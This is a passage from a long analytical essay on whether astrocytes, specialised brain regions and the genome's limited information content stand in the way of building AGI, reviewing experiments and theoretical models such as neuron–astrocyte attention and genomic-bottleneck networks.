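In WashU's *Overlooked cell type orchestrates brain rewiring*, Thomas Papouin, who led the study, described it as a challenge to the textbook view that norepinephrine tunes neurons directly. His description is fair for this effect, but not for everything norepinephrine does. The experiment measured one type of synapse in one brain region, in tissue outside the body. In the zebrafish, the initial burst of effort did not need the astrocytes' calcium signal.

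Astrocytes might also respond to more than norepinephrine. Guttenplan, Maxwell and colleagues (2024), in *Adrenergic signaling gates astrocyte responsiveness to neurotransmitters and control of neuronal activity*, studied the fruit fly larva's nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord. They silenced the neurons with a drug and then applied one transmitter after another. At first, the astrocytes responded only to tyramine and octopamine, the fly's versions of norepinephrine. About three minutes after exposure to tyramine, they also responded to dopamine, glutamate, acetylcholine and GABA (the brain's main inhibitory transmitter).

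The researchers call this "gating", because one chemical controls whether the others have any effect. For dopamine, the gate depends on how many receptors are on the cell's surface. Astrocytes normally pull their dopamine receptors inside, but tyramine slows this, so more receptors stay where dopamine can reach them. The rise in calcium that tyramine causes in astrocytes was not enough to open the gate. When the researchers produced an equally large rise by other means, the gate did not open.

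To test whether this affected the animal's behavior, Guttenplan and colleagues removed the dopamine receptor from the larvae's astrocytes and rolled the larvae onto their backs. The larvae crawled normally but took longer to right themselves. Norepinephrine also made rat astrocytes in a dish respond to a dose of dopamine that had been too weak before. In rats, norepinephrine may adjust astrocytes' sensitivity to dopamine rather than switch their response fully on or off.

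### The dispute over transmitter release

The pathway's most controversial step is the third, in which the astrocyte releases a substance that affects neurons. Few researchers doubt that astrocytes can do this when stimulated strongly enough. They disagree about whether it happens in a healthy animal, in response to natural signals and in amounts large enough to matter.

*Volume transmission signalling via astrocytes* describes two genetic experiments that seemed to show that calcium signals in astrocytes don't affect nearby excitatory synapses. In the first, researchers gave mouse astrocytes a receptor they don't normally have, so that the astrocytes could be activated without directly affecting neurons. Calcium rose in the astrocytes, but the nearby synapses behaved as before. In the second, researchers deleted a gene that astrocytes need for many of their calcium signals, and again the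 synapses did not change noticeably.

The experiments may conflict because researchers stimulate the cells in different ways. In another experiment, astrocytes released glutamate when light freed calcium directly inside them, but not when a drug raised their calcium by activating receptors. This somewhat weakens the case that release is natural, because calcium normally rises through receptors and light is an artificial trigger.

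The zebrafish results are stronger evidence about ATP than most earlier work because the animal's own behaviour triggered the release. Chen and colleagues also found that activating astrocytes raised ATP even when a drug had silenced the neurons, so the ATP was unlikely to come from neurons. But the source may differ elsewhere in the brain. A 2012 study they cite identified neurons as the source of the adenosine that damps their own activity.

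The evidence on other transmitters remains mixed, perhaps because astrocytes are not all alike. De Ceglia and colleagues reported in 2023 that only a specialised subset of astrocytes in the mouse hippocampus releases glutamate. *Gliotransmission of D-serine promotes thirst-directed behaviors in Drosophila* found that glutamate raised calcium in some fly astrocytes, lowered it in others and had no effect on the rest. Gating could also make results vary, since an astrocyte's response to a transmitter may depend on whether norepinephrine has reached it in the past few minutes.

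Researchers would have to resolve this dispute to copy a brain, but not to build a machine that stops wasting effort, because delayed inhibition has the same effect on behaviour whichever cell produces it.

### Astrocytes and memory

Giving up is a simple behaviour. Astrocytes would be much more relevant to general intelligence if they also stored memories.

When an animal learns something, a small group of neurons, called an engram, becomes active, and the same group becomes active again when the animal remembers. In *Learning-associated astrocyte ensembles regulate memory recall* (2024), Michael Williamson, Benjamin Deneen and their colleagues looked for a similar group of astrocytes. They trained mice to fear a place and labelled the hippocampal astrocytes that switched on the gene c-Fos, a common marker of recent activity. When they later reactivated the labelled astrocytes, the mice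 showed signs of recalling the fear. Deleting another gene, NFIA, from those astrocytes made recall worse.

*The astrocytic ensemble acts as a multiday trace to stabilize memory* (Dewa and colleagues, 2025) suggests how astrocytes might single out important experiences. After a frightening event, mouse astrocytes made more receptors for norepinephrine over the following day. If the mouse then recalled the event, the same cells responded more strongly and helped stabilise the memory.

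*Your brain's support cells keep their own time* (Hunterton, 2026) describes a 2026 study of the timing of astrocyte activity, in which Ryan Senne, Steve Ramirez and their colleagues fitted 14 mice with miniature microscopes and gave them four mild electric shocks in a chamber. After each shock, calcium peaked in different astrocytes at different times, and the order stayed much the same across shocks. Most peaks came within a few seconds, but a whole sequence lasted tens of seconds. Similar sequences appeared when the mice later returned to the chamber and received no shock, but not when they were in an unfamiliar chamber.

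These sequences may be part of the memory, or neurons may hold the memory and drive the astrocytes. Senne and colleagues didn't test this by blocking the sequences. Their microscope recorded only the large signals in the cell bodies, not the signals in the fine branches around synapses. The mice froze slightly less during the sequences than at other times, although freezing is the usual sign that a mouse remembers something frightening.

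Williamson and colleagues did interfere with the cells, so their study is better evidence that astrocytes affect recall. But a cell can be necessary for recall without storing anything. NFIA controls many other genes, and an astrocyte without it may simply support its neighbours badly. Astrocytes also help memory in more ordinary ways, such as by releasing lactate in response to norepinephrine, which neurons use as fuel while forming memories, according to *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior*. The Transmitter's *Are parts of the memory trace found in the ‘astroengram?’* (2026) says there is no firm proof that astrocytes take part in recall because suitable tools are lacking.

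Older experiments have the same difficulty. *A New Outlook on Mental Illnesses* describes one in which a toxin that damages glia in the prefrontal cortex produced despair-like behaviour, while a toxin that kills neurons there did not. The first toxin also changed the neurons' shape, so they may still have been the immediate cause of the behaviour.

### Long-range astrocyte networks

Astrocytes connect to one another through gap junctions, the same kind of channel that joins some neurons. Researchers used to trace these connections by injecting dye into a slice of brain and seeing how far it spread. This made the networks look small, because slicing cuts many of the connections and the dye has less than an hour to travel.

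Melissa Cooper, Shane Liddelow and their colleagues found a way to trace astrocyte networks in living mice. They used a virus to deliver an enzyme to astrocytes at a chosen spot, where it attached to the cells' gap junctions and chemically tagged the molecules that passed through. After a week, the researchers removed the brain, stained the tags and made the tissue transparent to see every astrocyte the tagged molecules had reached.

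The astrocyte networks extended across large parts of the brain. The Transmitter's *Astrocyte networks span large swaths of brain* reports that some linked regions that neurons don't connect directly. The networks also changed with experience. When the researchers trimmed the mice's whiskers for four weeks, the network starting from the cortex's whisker area shrank by about half and connected to different places, according to The Transmitter's *The silent majority*.

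*Nature* published the work in April 2026. When it was still a preprint, outside scientists asked for further checks, such as confirming that the virus had not infected the distant cells directly. If it had, those cells would have made their own tags, and the map would have shown connections that don't exist.

A connectome made only of neurons therefore omits a second set of physical links, as well as the chemical signals that travel without such links. The method shows where molecules can go, but not what they do there. Astrocytes are known to share glucose and lactate, so the network may work largely as a supply system that moves fuel from quiet regions to busy ones, which an AI system doesn't need. The network is more relevant to intelligence if it also carries signals that change how distant neurons respond, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

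### Human glia in mouse brains

Human astrocytes are larger and more branched than those of mice. If these differences contribute to human intelligence, human glia might improve a mouse's brain. Xiaoning Han, Maiken Nedergaard, Steven Goldman and their colleagues tested this in *Forebrain Engraftment by Human Glial Progenitor Cells Enhances Synaptic Plasticity and Learning in Adult Mice* (2013).

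Researchers injected newborn mice with human glial progenitors, immature cells that can develop into astrocytes. By adulthood, human cells had spread widely through the mice's forebrains. They kept their human size and shape, connected to the mouse astrocytes through gap junctions, and passed on calcium signals about three times as fast as the mouse cells did. Synapses in these mice also strengthened more readily. The mice learned faster than ordinary mice in several tests, including finding the exit of a maze and recognising a place where they had received a shock. Mice that received mouse progenitors instead showed no improvement, so the injection itself was not the cause.

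This is striking evidence that glia can affect learning, and that human glia differ from mouse glia in ways that matter. It is weaker evidence that glia account for what is special about human thought, because the mice became better at tasks that mice can already do and gained no new kind of ability. The effect also seems to work through the synapses, which changed more easily. The nearest equivalent in an artificial network would be a better learning rule, or just a higher learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters.

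### What an astrocyte could compute

Most of these experiments show that astrocytes matter without specifying a computation. Two theoretical papers propose one.

*Building Transformers from Neurons and Astrocytes* (Kozachkov, Kastanenka and Krotov, 2023) is about the transformer, the type of artificial network behind most leading language models. The main operation in a transformer is attention, which lets the network combine information from different words. Each earlier word t has a key kₜ, a list of numbers that represents what the word is relevant to, and a value vₜ, which holds the information it can contribute. The current word has a query q, which represents what it needs. The result is

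output = Σₜ e^(q·kₜ) vₜ / Σₜ e^(q·kₜ)

The product q·kₜ is large when the query and the key match. The bottom of the fraction makes the weights add up to 1, so the output is an average of the values in which better matches count for more. Suppose two earlier words have values of 8 and 4, and e^(q·k) is 3 for the first and 1 for the second. The output is (3 × 8 + 1 × 4) / (3 + 1) = 7, which is closer to the value of the better match.

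To do this with cells, Kozachkov and his co-authors replace e^(q·k) with an approximation, φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is a fixed function that a layer of neurons could compute. The query then no longer has to be compared with each word separately, and the formula becomes

output = H φ(q) / (a · φ(q)), with H = Σₜ vₜ φ(kₜ)ᵀ and a = Σₜ φ(kₜ)

H is a table of synaptic strengths. Each synapse grows stronger when the neurons on both sides of it are active together, following a standard theory of synaptic learning. As the words arrive, the astrocyte adds up the activity around it to produce the total a. When the query arrives, the astrocyte scales down all the synapses it touches by the same factor, a · φ(q). Astrocytes are well suited to this because each one contacts so many synapses at once.

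Timing is a problem for the theory. The astrocyte would have to adjust the synapses for each new query, and people take in several words a second, but the signals in the mouse and zebrafish experiments took seconds or longer. Some calcium signals in an astrocyte's fine branches are faster, but nobody has shown that they perform this division. Even if they do, the theory is poor support for a barrier to AGI, because language models already perform the same operation.

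The second paper, *Neuron–Astrocyte Associative Memory* (Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov, 2025), is about memory storage. An associative memory retrieves a whole pattern from part of it, as when a person recalls a song from a few notes. In the classic version, the Hopfield network, each of N neurons has a state xᵢ of +1 or −1, and each stored memory μ is a pattern of N such values, ξᵢ^μ. The neurons change their states in ways that reduce a quantity called the energy.

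E = −Σ_μ (Σᵢ ξᵢ^μ xᵢ)²

The inner sum measures how closely the current state matches memory μ. The network therefore moves towards the nearest memory, but recall becomes unreliable if the network has stored more than about 0.14N memories.

The new model can produce the same formula with a fourth power in place of the square, which makes the best match stand out more. If the current state has a match of 10 with one memory and 5 with another, squaring gives 100 and 25, a ratio of 4. Fourth powers give 10,000 and 625, a ratio of 16. The number of memories the network can store is then proportional to N³, so doubling the neurons multiplies the capacity by about eight instead of two.

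The astrocyte supplies the fourth power. An ordinary synapse links two neurons, i and j, so its strength can multiply only two states, xᵢ and xⱼ. An astrocyte branch at that synapse can communicate with a branch at another synapse, between neurons k and l. The link between the two branches involves four neurons, and its strength is

Tᵢⱼₖₗ = Σ_μ ξᵢ^μ ξⱼ^μ ξₖ^μ ξₗ^μ

If there is an astrocyte branch at every synapse, the model has about N² branches. It stores around N³ memories, so the number of memories per branch grows in proportion to N. Kozachkov and his co-authors point out that earlier biologically plausible memory models did not improve with size in this way. They suggest that the brain may store some memories in the links between astrocyte branches as well as in synapses.

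The advantage disappears if memory is measured per adjustable link strength instead of per cell or branch. The model needs about N⁴ strengths to store N³ memories of N bits each, so it stores a fixed amount of information per strength. A Hopfield network, which stores about N memories of N bits using N² strengths, also stores a fixed amount per strength. Astrocytes could therefore let a brain store more memory in a given number of cells, but the theory does not show that they use each strength more efficiently than synapses do. A separately adjustable link between every pair of branches would also be hard to achieve in a real astrocyte, since the signals between branches spread through shared fluid inside the cell. No experiment has yet shown that such links store memories.

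### Adding a slow signal to a machine

Much of what glia do has no purpose in a computer. Chips don't need cells to remove potassium or deliver lactate, and they don't need myelin, which speeds up signals along thin biological fibres. Microglia may improve a brain's circuits by removing synapses, but engineers can also delete weak connections from an artificial network.

The ability to change strategy is different, because AGI would certainly need it. A system that kept repeating a failed plan would not be intelligent in any useful sense. But the zebrafish experiments suggest that the basic mechanism is simple. An engineer could add the leaky counter c to a network as one more number that, when it passes a threshold, lowers m, the shared factor that imitates a neuromodulator.

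The memory values in the Expressive Leaky Memory neuron already work much like this counter. Since the 1990s, engineers have also built networks with gating, in which one signal controls how much of another passes through. A language model working on a long task can keep its failed attempts in the text it reads, so it needs no special part to record them. Deciding when a complicated plan has failed is much harder than counting failed swims, and an astrocyte-like counter would not remove that difficulty.

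Glial signals are slow, but they can still determine whether a fish swims at all, so AI Impacts went too far in arguing from their slowness that glia probably don't have a large computational role. Slowness does limit the kind of role glia can have. People recognise a face or understand a word in less than a second. A signal that takes several seconds can influence how ready the brain is for such a task, but it arrives too late to carry out the steps. Simulating it would also add little to the computing needed, since a program would rarely have to update it.

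The sceptic could still be right, because researchers know much less about astrocytes than about neurons. Alex Chen, first author on the 2025 zebrafish study, told Quanta Magazine that the field is conceptually not far ahead of where the study of neurons was in the 1950s. Beniaguev and his colleagues trained an artificial network to imitate a cortical neuron, but no one has done the same for an astrocyte. An astrocyte that combines signals from a million synapses in its fine branches might be much harder to imitate than a leaky counter.

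This ignorance is a serious obstacle to emulating a particular brain, and it could last for decades. For AGI, it leaves open the possibility that glia do something important that no artificial network can match, but none of the functions identified in experiments so far seems to be of that kind. If such a function exists, it most plausibly involves learning. The mice with human glia learned faster, and the work on fear memories suggests that astrocytes help determine which experiences are remembered. If astrocytes direct changes at synapses in a way that lets animals learn from very few examples, they would be relevant to a real weakness of artificial networks. Engineers might then use the same principle without needing the cells.

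## Brain regions, inborn structure and the genome

Neurons and glia form regions that differ in their cells, wiring and function. If intelligence needed every region, and each worked on its own principles, engineers would have to make many discoveries instead of one or two. That would support both the mechanism claim and the discovery claim. But a single fertilised egg has to carry the brain's inborn design, and the size of the genome limits how complex that design can be.

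### Five regions and how they connect

The cortex is a folded sheet, 2 to 4 millimetres thick, that covers most of the brain. Different areas handle vision, hearing, touch, movement, language and planning. The thalamus, near the brain's centre, sends incoming sensory information to the right areas of cortex, as *Building a bridal chamber* (2010) describes. It also carries signals from one area of cortex to another, and the cortex sends many fibres back to it.

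The hippocampus stores memories of events and helps an animal keep track of where it is. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events, but he could still talk and reason. He could also learn new movements, although he didn't remember practising them.

The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, help choose between possible actions. Their output neurons fire constantly and inhibit the thalamus. An action can go ahead when the neurons suppressing it briefly stop firing. Dopamine, a neuromodulator, adjusts these circuits when an action turns out better or worse than expected. According to the computer science magazine cs4fn, researchers at Bristol and Sheffield wrote out a statistical procedure as a neural network and found that it closely resembled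 the wiring of the basal ganglia.

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. It makes movements smooth and accurate by learning from errors, and also contributes to language and planning.

These regions work in loops. When someone reaches for a cup, the thalamus passes signals from the eyes to the visual cortex, and other areas of cortex prepare possible movements. The basal ganglia release one of these movements through the thalamus. The cerebellum receives a copy of the command and sends corrections to the cortex, also through the thalamus.

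### Thousands of cell types

In 2023 Kimberly Siletti and her colleagues published an atlas of cell types across the adult human brain. They measured which genes were active in more than 3 million cell nuclei, taken from about 100 places in the brains of three donors. They sorted the cells into 461 clusters and then into 3,313 finer ones.

The total of 3,313 depends on how many cells researchers sample and how finely they divide them, so it is not a count of the different kinds of computing part in the brain. A mouse atlas from the same year has about 5,300 clusters, though the human brain is generally considered more complex. Two types can also use different genes and still respond to their inputs in the same way. Much of the variety that Siletti and colleagues found was in evolutionarily old regions such as the brainstem, which controls breathing and other basic functions, rather than in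 the cortex.

Researchers have also begun to map how these cell types arise. The Allen Institute's *Scientists complete first drafts of developing mammalian brain cell atlases* (2025) announces the first detailed maps of brain development in species from mouse to human. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Broad Collaboration Produces High-Resolution Atlas of Developing Human Brain* (2026) reports that mice, monkeys and people use similar sequences of gene activity to make cortical neurons. Human neurons take many years to mature fully, which lets people keep learning from experience for longer than other species.

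### The case for many specialised parts

In 2014 the psychologist Gary Marcus, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone and the computer scientist Thomas Dean argued in *Science* that researchers may be wrong to look for a single circuit that explains the whole cortex. After nearly four decades, neuroscientists still had not agreed on whether such a circuit existed or what it computed. Marcus and his co-authors suggested that the cortex instead has a varied set of basic operations, somewhat like the instructions built into a computer chip. One operation might hold information briefly, another might route it, and a third might link a role to whatever fills it, as when working out who did what to whom in a sentence. Different areas would combine these operations in different ways.

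They also pointed out that deep learning had made little progress in reasoning and in understanding language. This was fair in 2014, but large language models, which repeat nearly identical layers many times, have since become good at both. The argument about the brain could still be right, because training may produce many different operations inside a uniform network. If so, however, engineers wouldn't have to discover the operations one by one.

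Wack (2026) goes further in a perspective article, arguing that vertebrate intelligence has four levels (rodent, primate, human and cetacean) that differ in architecture, not just in scale. He proposes that the loop between cortex and thalamus sets the timing for the rest of the cortex, and that intelligence fails when this timing degrades. The proposal is theoretical, and even if it describes brains correctly, a computer already has a clock to coordinate its steps.

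### The case for one method in the cortex

The physiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978 that the neocortex uses the same basic circuit everywhere. On this view, visual cortex handles vision because it receives signals from the eyes, and would do something else if it received other signals.

Mriganka Sur and his colleagues at MIT tested something close to this in newborn ferrets. They cut off the auditory thalamus from its usual input and removed some of the normal targets of fibres from the eyes. The fibres instead grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals on to auditory cortex. Neurons there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as neurons in visual cortex do, although the map they formed was less orderly.

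The ferrets could also use these signals. In an experiment published in 2000, the team rewired one hemisphere of each ferret and left the other normal. They trained the animals to go to one spout when they heard a sound and to another when they saw a light, showing the light only to the normal hemisphere. When they then put the light where only the rewired pathway could detect it, the ferrets went to the light spout. The ferrets could also tell striped patterns apart through this pathway, but not as finely as through the normal one.

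The human brain shows similar flexibility. In people blind from an early age, the visual cortex is active when they read Braille, and disrupting it with magnetic pulses causes reading errors.

These results are strong evidence that different areas of cortex share much of their machinery, but not that all areas are identical. The rewired cortex processed visual input less well than visual cortex does, and areas differ in the density of their neurons and the thickness of their layers. Sensory areas also all have a broadly similar task, finding patterns in a stream of signals, so the experiments are weaker evidence about areas that plan or reason.

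### Living without part of the brain

In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who had been born without a cerebellum. She hadn't walked unaided until she was seven, and people outside her family couldn't easily understand her speech until she was about six. As an adult she walked unsteadily, slurred her words slightly and had a mild intellectual impairment. But she understood language, and she was married with a daughter. Jonathan Keleher, an American born without a cerebellum, lived independently and had an office job when NPR reported on him in 2015. He had needed long, deliberate practice to learn skills that others pick up without thinking, and his balance and speech were still affected.

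Both patients lacked a cerebellum, which normally holds about 80% of the brain's neurons. This weakens the claim about size, at least if it relies on a count of neurons. Such cases are rare, though, and doctors who test these patients carefully usually find some difficulty with thinking as well as movement.

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one cerebral hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy. Dorit Kliemann and her colleagues (2019) scanned six adults who had lost a hemisphere in childhood. All six had good language skills, and their remaining hemisphere contained the usual networks of regions, with stronger links between networks than in people with both hemispheres. People usually rely more on the right hemisphere to recognise faces and more on the left to recognise words. Michael Granovetter and his colleagues (2022) tested both skills in a larger group of patients, who averaged over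 80% correct on each, whichever hemisphere they had, but did worse than people with both.

One hemisphere can't take over all of the other's functions. Patients usually lose sight in half of the visual field and have little fine control of the hand opposite the surgery. Many also have intellectual disabilities, often because of the disease that made surgery necessary. Age also matters, since adults who have large strokes in the left hemisphere often never fully recover their language.

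These cases are evidence that brain functions are not tied to fixed locations, but they are weaker evidence that the brain can work without different kinds of parts. A person with one hemisphere still has a cortex, a thalamus, a hippocampus and basal ganglia on the remaining side. The hippocampus is harder to do without. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and her colleagues described three young people with early damage to the hippocampus on both sides. They attended ordinary schools and learned to speak, read and remember facts about as well as many of their classmates. But they could not reliably remember what had happened during the day or find their way around familiar places, and the rest of the brain never compensated for this.

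AGI would probably also need some memory for events. But a computer can store a record of what happened without anything like a hippocampus, though deciding which records are worth retrieving is harder.

### Parts that learn and parts that steer

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain in a way that accommodates both sides. His "learning subsystem" includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the cerebellum and much of the basal ganglia, and makes up about 96% of the brain's volume. He thinks these regions "learn from scratch", meaning that their output is initially as useless as that of an untrained artificial network. Their learning rules and large-scale wiring are inborn, but their knowledge is not. His "steering subsystem" consists mainly of the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region that regulates hunger, thirst and hormones. It contains inborn circuits for reflexes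 and drives, and sends the rest of the brain signals that mark things as good or bad.

This division would make AGI easier to build, because a machine would need powerful learning methods but could do without most of the steering subsystem, such as the circuits for hunger and breathing. The great variety of cell types in the brainstem would be mostly irrelevant. A machine would still need some goal or source of reward, and developers who wanted it to care about people might want to understand human social drives in detail.

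Some evidence suggests that the learning regions begin with more structure than Byrnes allows. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador points out in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019) that monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer faces when they first see them, and that young rats form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest. He thinks the animals are born with a basic structure and that experience fills in particular faces and places. Byrnes's view can explain some of this, because a simple circuit in the brainstem could direct attention to faces, and the cortex can start learning before birth from waves of activity in the retina. But such explanations also make Byrnes's view hard to test.

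### How much design fits in a genome

Whether the brain has one learning method or hundreds of specialised parts, its inborn design has to be inherited. DNA has four bases, so each base can carry 2 bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion of them:

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 0.8 gigabytes

A person inherits two copies of the genome, but they are nearly the same, so the second adds little information. A list of the brain's connections would take about 4.1 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 660,000 times as much as one copy of the genome. Even if the genome only listed connections, it could specify fewer than one in half a million of them.

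The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain, and a short rule can produce a very large network. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. The genome also has to specify the rest of the body, and much of its sequence seems to have no function. Researchers at Oxford estimated in 2014 that natural selection preserves only about 8% of the sequence, which comes to about 64 million bytes.

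### The dispute between Kurzweil and Myers

Kurzweil used a similar calculation to argue that people overestimate the brain's complexity. At the Singularity Summit in August 2010, he said that removing repetition from the genome would reduce it from 800 million bytes to about 50 million. He attributed half of this to the brain and equated that half to a million lines of code. He had made the argument before in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, where he estimated the useful part of the whole genome at 23 million bytes and explained that it specifies processes that begin with much randomness and then organise themselves.

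The biologist PZ Myers called Kurzweil's premise "utterly false" in a reply that Gizmodo also published, as *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*. He described the genome as a collection of molecular tools and conditional logic that makes cells respond to their surroundings. The brain takes shape through interactions between cells, and biologists understand only a tiny fraction of these.

Kurzweil answered that he meant the genome limits how much information the brain can contain before it interacts with its environment, and that he had never proposed to work out the brain's design by reading the genome. He also corrected a press report that he expected scientists to reverse-engineer the brain within one decade, when he had said two. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, wrote that he didn't care which, because Kurzweil had given no good reason for any date.

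The neurologist Steven Novella mostly sided with Myers in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). He argued that no brain exists before it interacts with the environment, because development depends on input throughout. For example, the visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, and the language areas need exposure to language. He also objected to Kurzweil's claim that the brain repeats a few simple modules, one about ten billion times in the cerebellum and another about a billion times in the cortex. Novella argued that each copy has its own connections to other regions and the body, so describing one module and adding "repeat a billion times" would leave out something important.

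Kurzweil was right that inheritance limits the brain's inborn design. Interactions between cells can turn a small amount of information into a complex structure, but they follow from the genome, the contents of the egg, the laws of physics, chance and the environment. Chance makes brains differ from one another without adding useful design. The environment adds useful information, as Novella says, and an adult's brain contains far more information than the genome could hold. But this doesn't make AGI harder in the way Novella suggests, because developers can give a machine experience too, as training data.

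Kurzweil's figure of 50 million bytes is less well supported than his general point. He described it as the result of lossless compression, from which the original can be recovered exactly. But DNA compression programs still use about 1.6 bits per base, or more than 600 million bytes for the whole genome, because its repeated stretches have accumulated different mutations. Fifty million bytes is a reasonable estimate of how much of the genome matters, and is close to the 64 million bytes estimated from natural selection.

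Kurzweil's conclusion is even weaker. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* quotes him as writing that the brain is "at least 100 million times simpler than it appears". A million lines of code is short compared with a list of synapses, but it is still a large program. It could hold 2,000 lines for each of 500 different regions, so the size of the genome can't show whether the brain has one general method or hundreds of special ones. Kurzweil himself expected hundreds of regions, each with different methods.

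### Zador's genomic bottleneck

Zador used the mismatch between genome and wiring to develop a theory of why animals learn so quickly. Artificial networks of the time needed very many labelled examples, more than 10 million in one case. A child who received one labelled example per second would need almost four months without sleep to match that, and parents label very little of what a child sees. Many researchers concluded that children must have a much better method for learning without labels.

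Zador thinks this can't be the main explanation, because many animals have hardly any time to learn. Spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch, and colts walk within hours of birth. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows typical of their own species. Zador argues that most of the learning happened through evolution, and that the results are stored in the genome as rules for wiring the brain. He calls the limit on what the genome can pass on the "genomic bottleneck".

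On this account, training an artificial network corresponds to evolution and individual learning combined, so it is unfair to compare the amount of data the network needs with the amount a child needs, since the child starts with the results of hundreds of millions of years of selection. The comparison is limited by the size of the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte, while a model with a trillion parameters, at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Most of what a person knows about history or chemistry cannot be inherited.

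Zador also suggests that the bottleneck is useful. A small genome can't store every detail of past environments, so it has room only for general rules, which are more likely to work in new situations. He notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of the human one, so evolution could have given people a larger genome. The comparison is only weak support for his idea, because many large genomes are full of repeated sequences with no known function.

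He also argued that only a machine structured like a brain could match human abilities, because those abilities are specialised rather than general. In 2019 he pointed out that artificial networks were nowhere near a four-year-old in language or reasoning. He expected these skills to be fairly easy to add once AI had reached the level of a mouse, which he thought was the hard part. AI developers have since made far more progress with language and reasoning than with the physical skills of a mouse. This counts against his claim that human abilities require a brain-like design, but it mostly doesn't affect his account of how animals learn.

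### Networks grown from smaller networks

Zador and three colleagues later tested whether a small "genome" could produce a working artificial network in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). A larger network performed a task, and a smaller one, serving as the genome, generated the larger one's weights. The smaller network took the labels of two units, each a string of binary digits, and output the strength of the connection between them.

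The researchers briefly trained the large network on the task, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. They started the next round from this imperfect copy, and repeated the process hundreds of times. They then measured how well the large network did with weights generated by the small network and no further training, which corresponds to an animal's ability at birth.

In the first test, the large network had 636,010 parameters and learned to recognise handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. A small "genome" network with 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer, generated a large network that scored 94% without any training. A genome with 613 parameters generated one that scored 79%. Shuffling the generated weights reduced the score to chance, so the genome had encoded their arrangement and not just their typical sizes.

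| Task | Compression | Performance before any training |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% correct (98% for a fully trained network) |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% correct |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% correct (89% for a fully trained network) |
| BeamRider, a video game | about 3,500-fold | Close to that of a trained network |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | 4.9-fold | Close to that of a trained network |

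The evidence that the bottleneck helps with new tasks is mixed. The digit network, starting from compressed weights, learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than a network starting from random weights. The photograph network started from a higher score, but then improved no faster than an uncompressed network would have from the same score. But when the researchers moved only its first layer to a new task, reading house numbers, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for the uncompressed one. Without compression, the simulated cheetah often learned to slide or tumble forwards, which earned a high score but worked badly when the researchers increased gravity by half. The compressed versions ran normally and adapted faster.

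A compression of 3,500-fold is still far short of the 660,000-fold or more that a human brain requires. The method might scale well, because doubling the number of units adds only one binary digit to each label. But a small network with a label for every unit might still fail to produce useful wiring, and nobody has tried the method at anything like the size of a brain. Shuvaev and colleagues also say that their procedure is not a realistic model of development or evolution. The "genome" learns directly from what the large network learned during its life, whereas animals do not pass on their learned synapses. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version that is closer to biology in one way, because it generates a range of likely strengths for each connection instead of a fixed value.

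A newer experiment is relevant to Novella's objection about repeated modules. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) trained networks on working-memory tests. In one test, the network read a stream of 0s and 1s and had to report whether the last two digits contained an odd number of 1s, then also do this for the last three digits, and so on up to the last 40. Each time the network succeeded, the researchers added a copy of its first module to handle the next length.

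Copying the connections inside a module worked, but earlier research had found that copying the connections between modules did not, so Novella was right that repetition alone may not be enough. However, a small network with three layers of 16 units could generate every connection between modules from the positions of the two neurons and the number of the module. The number of parameters hardly grew as modules were added, whereas it grew with every module when researchers trained those connections directly. The generated connections were also very similar from one module to the next, which suggests that small variations on a shared pattern were enough. For modules of fewer than 60 neurons, the generated networks also withstood random changes to their connections better.

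### How a cell could know where it is

These experiments give every unit a label and assume that something can read it. Cells in a growing brain don't start with such labels, so each one needs a way to detect its position and develop accordingly. Biologists have mostly explained this through chemicals that spread from a source and weaken with distance. Diffusion alone works over about 50 to 100 cells. A brain is much larger, and extending the signals' range requires additional machinery, which the genome would also have to specify.

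Kerstjens, Engert and colleagues (2026), in *A lineage-based model of scalable positional information in vertebrate brain development*, propose that cells also inherit information about their position. When a cell divides, its two daughters have nearly the same pattern of gene activity as the parent, with small differences:

c(daughter) = c(parent) + δ

Here c is a list of how active each gene is and δ is a random change. The daughters' descendants inherit these changes and add their own. Because cells tend to stay near their relatives, gene activity reflects location at several scales. Changes from the earliest divisions distinguish large regions, and later changes distinguish smaller areas within them. Stan Kerstjens, in Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *A new theory of brain development*, compares this to people settling near their parents, so that neighbouring regions of a country share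 ancestry without anyone planning it.

*Eigengene reveals invariant global spatial patterns across mouse and fish brain development* (Kerstjens, Engert and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the supporting data. The team simulated 14 rounds of cell division, which produced 16,384 cells with 1,000 genes each. They looked for the "eigengene", the weighted combination of genes that accounts for the most variation between cells. It separated the descendants of the first two daughter cells into two large, continuous regions. A model in which cells copied only their neighbours did not produce this pattern.

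The researchers calculated the eigengene, a weighted combination of gene activity, from 1,256 genes in mouse embryos about 11 days old. It divided the brain into an upper and a lower region. The same combination produced almost the same division at every later stage up to 56 days after birth, even though individual genes switched on and off in different places. It also produced a similar division in zebrafish larvae, whose ancestors separated from those of mice more than 400 million years ago. Random sets of about 50 genes gave largely the same result.

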